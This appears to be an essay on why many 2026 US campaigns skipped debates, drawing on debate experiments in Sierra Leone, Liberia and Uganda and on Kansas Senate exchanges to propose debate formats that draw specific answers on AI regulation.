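CBS News' *How political debates became high-risk and low-reward in the viral era* (2026) reports that half of the 2026 Senate races and a third of the governors' races went without a debate between the major-party candidates. It attributes this to candidates having more to lose than to gain from debating. In Maine's Senate debate on October 15, the Democrat, Troy Jackson, told Senator Susan Collins to "shut up", and the remark was still an issue a week before the election.

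Campaign strategists gave Elliott a similar account in *The New Campaign Strategy* (2026). They said that few voters watch debates and that careful local coverage reaches fewer people than the gaffes partisan outlets clip and spread. Jon Ossoff and Abdul El-Sayed both made fairly concrete proposals on frontier AI in September. But the lines that spread online from their October 8 debates against their opponents were Ossoff's accusation that his rival had hired "half the Third Reich" and El-Sayed's description of Mike Rogers as "weak, cowardly".

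Candidates can also reach voters without debating. In *Debate-shy* (Caputo and Nichols, 2026), Brett O'Donnell, who prepares Republicans for debates, said that campaigns now have far more money and can use social media. He also doubted that people who lose patience with a 15-second video would watch an hour-long debate.

Candidates often gave personal reasons for declining to debate. Amy Acton, the Democrat running for governor of Ohio, said she would not give Vivek Ramaswamy a platform. She also wanted a "conditional moratorium" on data centers, and in a debate Ramaswamy could have asked what the conditions were. Tommy Tuberville, running for governor of Alabama, said he saw "no reason to get up there and argue about differences of opinion".

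The table gives the counts from ABC News' *Midterm candidates dumping debates* (2026).

| Election | Governors' races without a debate | Senate races without a debate |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2 of 36 | No figure |
| 2022 | 8 of 36 | 14 of 35 |
| 2024 | No figure | 9 of 34 |
| 2026, as of September 25 | 21 of 36 | 21 of 35 |

The last row exaggerates the decline, because campaigns still had more than five weeks to agree on dates. In late October, CBS News put the share at a third of the governors' races, which would be 12 of 36. That is more than in 2022, but the increase is much smaller than the one based on ABC's count. The Senate figures also rose as well as fell, since debates were more common in 2024 than in 2022.

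In September, Caputo and Nichols found no debates scheduled in five of ten closely watched races for governor, compared with two of the same ten in 2022. Iowa, by contrast, had four debates for governor, up from one in 2022. In Texas, James Talarico had accepted three invitations to televised debates, while Ken Paxton had accepted none by late September. Of the two, only Paxton had taken no position on the safety of the major AI companies' models.

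A host can go ahead with a debate when a candidate doesn't attend. In Georgia on October 12, Keisha Lance Bottoms appeared beside an empty lectern after Rick Jackson, her Republican opponent for governor, stayed away. Political Wire's *Rick Jackson Didn’t Show Up for Gubernatorial Debate* (2026) quotes her accusing him of hiding "behind his billions". The lectern made his refusal visible, much as a blank beside a rival's written answer does. But no opponent was there to question Bottoms's positions, and she used some of the time to attack his absence.

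### Debates in Sierra Leone

Candidates who agree to debate differ from those who refuse, so comparing races with and without debates is a poor way to measure their effects. Researchers have avoided this problem in three African countries by randomly choosing who took part in debates or who watched the recordings.

*Debates* (Bidwell, Casey and Glennerster 2018) studied the effects of showing voters filmed debates between candidates before Sierra Leone's 2012 parliamentary election. The study covered 224 polling centers in 28 constituencies, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Debates*. Teams screened the films at large public gatherings in randomly chosen places. People there learned more about politics, were more likely to vote for a candidate who shared their policy views, and gave more votes to the better candidates. Candidates responded by spending more on campaigning in the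 communities that had seen the films.

The researchers also showed individual voters different material to find out which part of a debate mattered. Green reports in *Brief 37* that some saw a debate, some saw a short clip in which candidates introduced themselves, and some heard a radio-style summary. Voters responded to both charisma and facts about policy and qualifications. A journalist's plain summary of two positions on AI audits might therefore give voters some of what a debate does, without rewarding the smoother speaker.

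Bidwell, Casey and Glennerster (2015) reported in *Debates* that members of parliament who had taken part in debates did more in their constituencies during their first year in office and spent more on local development. This result bears most on accountability, but the comparisons rest on at most 28 elected members, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

It is also unclear why debating changed their behavior. J-PAL's *Debates* argues that a debate leaves a public record of candidates' commitments, which voters can use later. Alternatively, voters may have learned what a member of parliament is supposed to do, and would have expected more from any winner. Only the first explanation requires candidates to have given specific rather than vague answers.

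### Liberia and Uganda

For Liberia's 2017 election, the nonprofit Internews ran 129 debates across all 73 districts of the House of Representatives, according to Reardon in *Brief 55*. The format was close to what a technical subject such as AI regulation needs. Every debate followed a standard plan designed to get policy promises out of the candidates, and community radio stations that reached 90% of the electorate rebroadcast the recordings shortly before the vote.

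Debate organizers feared that leading candidates would stay away, so Bowles and Larreguy (2020), in *Who Debates, Who Wins?*, randomly varied how hard they pressed candidates in each district to attend. Extra pressure brought in many more leading candidates, but incumbents gained votes at challengers' expense. The incumbents who gave in tended to share their constituents' priorities, while the challengers who gave in showed no such pattern.

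A voluntary debate on AI would probably attract the same kinds of candidates as a questionnaire. One remedy is to penalize candidates who refuse. New Jersey, for example, requires candidates for governor who take public matching funds to debate.

In Uganda, researchers recorded separate interviews with nearly 100 parliamentary candidates in 11 constituencies, asking about their background, policy preferences and plans, according to NYU Abu Dhabi's *Meet the Candidates*. They then screened the videos in those constituencies before the 2015 party primaries and the 2016 general election.

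Ugandan voters knew less about opposition candidates than about ruling-party candidates. *Closing the Gap* (Platas and Raffler, 2020) found that screenings of candidate videos narrowed that gap and improved opinions of the opposition more than of the ruling party. An earlier draft, *The Limits of Partisanship* (Platas and Raffler, 2018), covered 480 polling stations and reported that the videos changed how people voted, even though party loyalty strongly predicts votes in Uganda.

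The Ugandan format of separate interviews addresses some of the objections that American candidates raised in 2026. Candidates cannot interrupt each other or trade insults, and one candidate's refusal does not cancel the event for the other. Governor Katie Hobbs of Arizona declined to debate in both 2022 and 2026, and in 2022 she asked for separate televised interviews instead. In a separate interview, though, no rival is present to challenge a vague answer, so the interviewer has to do it.

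### What carries over to richer countries

The researchers chose to work in Sierra Leone partly because voters there had little other information about candidates. In rich democracies, voters already know the parties and see a great deal of campaign material. In *How Do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?* (2023), Caroline Le Pennec and Vincent Pons compared what people in such countries said before and after 56 televised debates held since 1952, and found no sign that the debates helped voters settle on a choice.

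AI policy could be an exception. Most candidates have no record on frontier models, so an American voter may know as little about their views on audits as a Sierra Leonean voter knew about a parliamentary candidate, and a debate would then give voters new information. No experiment has tested this, and the information would matter only for voters who care enough about AI to act on it.

The effect on officeholders is harder to transfer to the United States. A Sierra Leonean member of parliament represents about 40,000 people, who can see whether the member visits and whether a project gets built. A US senator represents hundreds of thousands or millions, and almost none of them could observe an audit of a frontier model. The researchers also took the films to people who would otherwise not have seen them. A specific debate promise by a US politician would probably influence later behavior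 only if reporters or opponents repeated it.

### How AI came up on the debate stage

Moderators asked no questions about AI in the 2024 presidential debates or in the vice-presidential debate on October 1. Kamala Harris mentioned it once, in the September debate on ABC, while answering a question about tariffs. The rules gave each candidate two minutes to answer, two to rebut and one more for follow-ups. Since no question was about AI, nobody used the follow-up minute to ask what winning the AI race with China would require of American developers.

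By 2026, debate moderators were asking candidates about AI. In Kansas, Senator Roger Marshall, a Republican, debated his Democratic challenger, the pastor Adam Hamilton, at the State Fair on September 12, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Jacobs (2026) reported in *Marshall, Hamilton clash over tariffs, agriculture at State Fair debate* that both saw great potential in AI and wanted safeguards. Marshall compared its risks to early fears about nuclear technology. Hamilton wanted guardrails while the country kept competing with China and Russia, and said that this might be "one place where we both agree".

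They could agree easily because neither had named a rule. Marshall was more definite on data centers and supported local control, including county moratoriums. Voting for a federal law that overrode those moratoriums would contradict that position. Hamilton asked how Marshall could favor both moratoriums and tax benefits for data centers, but Jacobs reports no answer.

Eighteen days later, Marshall voted to advance a related bill that would have made utility regulators consider charging large power customers for the grid upgrades they need. The vote was 57 to 43, short of the required 60, according to Salina Post's *Despite Moran, Marshall's vote Data Center Bill falls short in Senate* (2026). At the fair, he had listed energy demand among the things policymakers must consider. That remark was consistent with voting either way, since Democrats opposed the bill for being too weak.

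In the Kansas Senate candidates' last debate, on October 21, Hamilton called for a federal AI regulator modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. When pressed to name specific regulations he would support, he said, "You know what? I'm not sure, to be honest," according to Scott (2026), in *Kansas Senate Rivals Clash Over Trump, AI Regulation, And Gender*. Marshall preferred a "light touch" focused on national security, transparency, child protection and privacy. Hamilton replied that AI was potentially an existential threat and that a light touch would not be enough.

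Without the follow-up, viewers would have heard only the comparison with nuclear power, which sounds like a plan. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, so the comparison could mean that Hamilton wanted to license AI developers, but his admission showed that he had not worked out his proposal in that much detail. He did commit to creating a regulator, though, and voting against every bill that set one up would contradict that commitment. Marshall's list is compatible with a law that only requires companies to publish safety plans, but probably not with licensing.

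Hamilton's candor may have hurt him, since a fluent dodge earned better ratings in the experiment than a halting answer to the actual question. He could have improved his answer by adding a deadline or a condition, such as a promise to publish a list of rules before the election.

The table judges the main exchanges by whether a later vote or decision could contradict what the candidate said.

| Debate | What the candidate said | Could a later act contradict it? |
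|---|---|---|
| Presidential, September 2024 | Harris: the US should win the AI race | No |
| Kansas Senate, September 12, 2026 | Both: AI needs safeguards | No |
| Kansas Senate, September 12, 2026 | Marshall: counties may impose data center moratoriums | Yes, a vote to override them |
| California governor, September 30, 2026 | Becerra: would "of course" try to limit data center growth, then work with communities | Partly, if he never proposed a limit |
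| Kansas Senate, October 21, 2026 | Hamilton: create a federal AI regulator | Partly, since its powers are open |
| Kansas Senate, October 21, 2026 | Marshall: a "light touch" | Partly, a vote for licensing |

The clearest statement was again about data centers. The State Fair debate also shows how much the clarity of an answer depends on the question. When asked about President Trump's proposal to pay every adult $5,000, Hamilton rejected it and Marshall said he would study it before deciding. Both answers were clear because the proposal had an amount and an author. Marshall also told the audience twice that they would know where he stood.

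### The climate town halls of 2019

Kansas voters heard the candidates discuss AI and at least seven other subjects in an hour, including tariffs, Iran, the border and each man's personal controversies. An even split of the time would have given each candidate less than four minutes on AI. On September 4, 2019, CNN gave ten Democratic presidential candidates about 40 minutes each on climate change alone.

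CNN held the forum after the Democratic Party refused to host a climate debate. The party said it could not hold a debate for every cause. The candidates appeared one after another over seven hours and took questions from the network's hosts and from an audience that included activists and students.

With that much time, candidates had to go beyond their shared general aim. Elizabeth Warren said she would build no new nuclear plants and start phasing out existing ones, while Cory Booker argued that the country could not meet its climate goals without nuclear power, so voters who cared about the subject could choose between them. Harris told a questioner, "There's no question I'm in favor of banning fracking," a method of extracting oil and gas that is very important to Pennsylvania's economy.

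Harris joined Joe Biden's ticket in 2020, and he did not want to ban fracking. In the September 2024 debate, a moderator asked why she had changed her position, and she answered, "I will not ban fracking." Her 2019 town hall statement had been precise enough for a journalist to hold against her five years later. The episode fits Page's theory of why candidates avoid divisive specifics well, since her 2019 answer pleased climate activists in a primary but became a liability in a swing state.

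A forum on AI would have a similar weakness. Primary candidates facing an audience of worried activists might promise to halt frontier research and then drop the promise by the general election, though voters would at least be able to see the change.

A single-subject event also draws fewer viewers. The town halls averaged about 1.1 million, while each of CNN's two Democratic debates that July drew more than eight million. The candidates never shared the stage, so Booker could not press Warren on how she would replace nuclear power. The evening suggests that more time on a subject produces more detail, but it is only one case. Climate activists had spent years pushing these candidates to publish plans, and the campaigns had written many of those plans before the broadcast. Few candidates would come to an AI town hall with as much already written.

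No party has yet held a debate for the 2028 nomination, so organizers could still plan a shorter version. Three candidates who disagree about certification, audits and a halt could discuss AI together for 45 minutes, which would still allow detailed answers while letting rivals respond to each other.

### What each feature does to a technical question

A short answer leaves enough time for a pledge on AI regulation. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so a candidate could say the 40-word pledge in the four-level table at the start in 16 seconds, about the length of the online video that O'Donnell thinks tries people's patience. One minute is too short to explain why audits are better than licensing, so a one-minute limit suits questions about what a candidate would do better than questions about the reasons. These conclusions rest on a calculation of speaking time, and no study has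 compared answer lengths on AI.

Follow-up questions have better support, though most of it comes from single cases like Hamilton's. Their value depends on moderators asking both candidates. If a moderator presses one candidate for specific rules and lets the other stop at a "light touch", viewers may conclude that only the first has no plan. A fixed rule, such as one follow-up for each candidate on every question, would prevent that. Debates could just as easily keep the question on the screen, which helped viewers catch dodges in Rogers and Norton's experiments.

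Yes-or-no rounds produce the most easily checked answers but also the most misunderstandings. In a June 2019 debate, moderators asked Democratic candidates to raise a hand if they would abolish private health insurance in favor of a government plan. Kamala Harris raised hers, then said the next day that she had thought the question was about her own insurance. At a Republican debate in August 2023, moderators asked for a show of hands on whether human behavior causes climate change. Ron DeSantis objected that the candidates were "not schoolchildren," and there was no clear count.

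AI terms such as "licensing" and "kill switch" would cause more confusion of this kind. A moderator could read out one sentence describing the duty, ask each candidate for a yes or no, and then give them 30 seconds to state any conditions.

Giving candidates the questions in advance would prevent them from blaming vague answers on surprise. Hamilton's "I'm not sure" was a fair reply to a question he may not have expected, but it would have sounded much worse if he had known for a week that it was coming. Advance notice alone does not produce detailed answers, as the uneven written responses to ScienceDebate showed. Organizers could send campaigns the subject and the text of a bill a week ahead but withhold the follow-up questions, so that staff could not script the whole exchange.

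No experiment has compared expert questioners with ordinary moderators on a technical subject, so any claim that experts help rests on plausibility. A political journalist can read out a prepared question about what a promised audit would check, but an expert is more likely to notice when the answer sounds right and isn't. Experts can also lose the audience by asking about computing thresholds, which a candidate has good reason to leave to an agency.

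Choosing the expert would be difficult too. Many people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, own shares in those companies or belong to groups that want to stop them. A host could seat an engineer from a developer beside a researcher from a safety group and have them agree on the questions beforehand, but campaigns looking for a reason to skip the debate could then object to either one.
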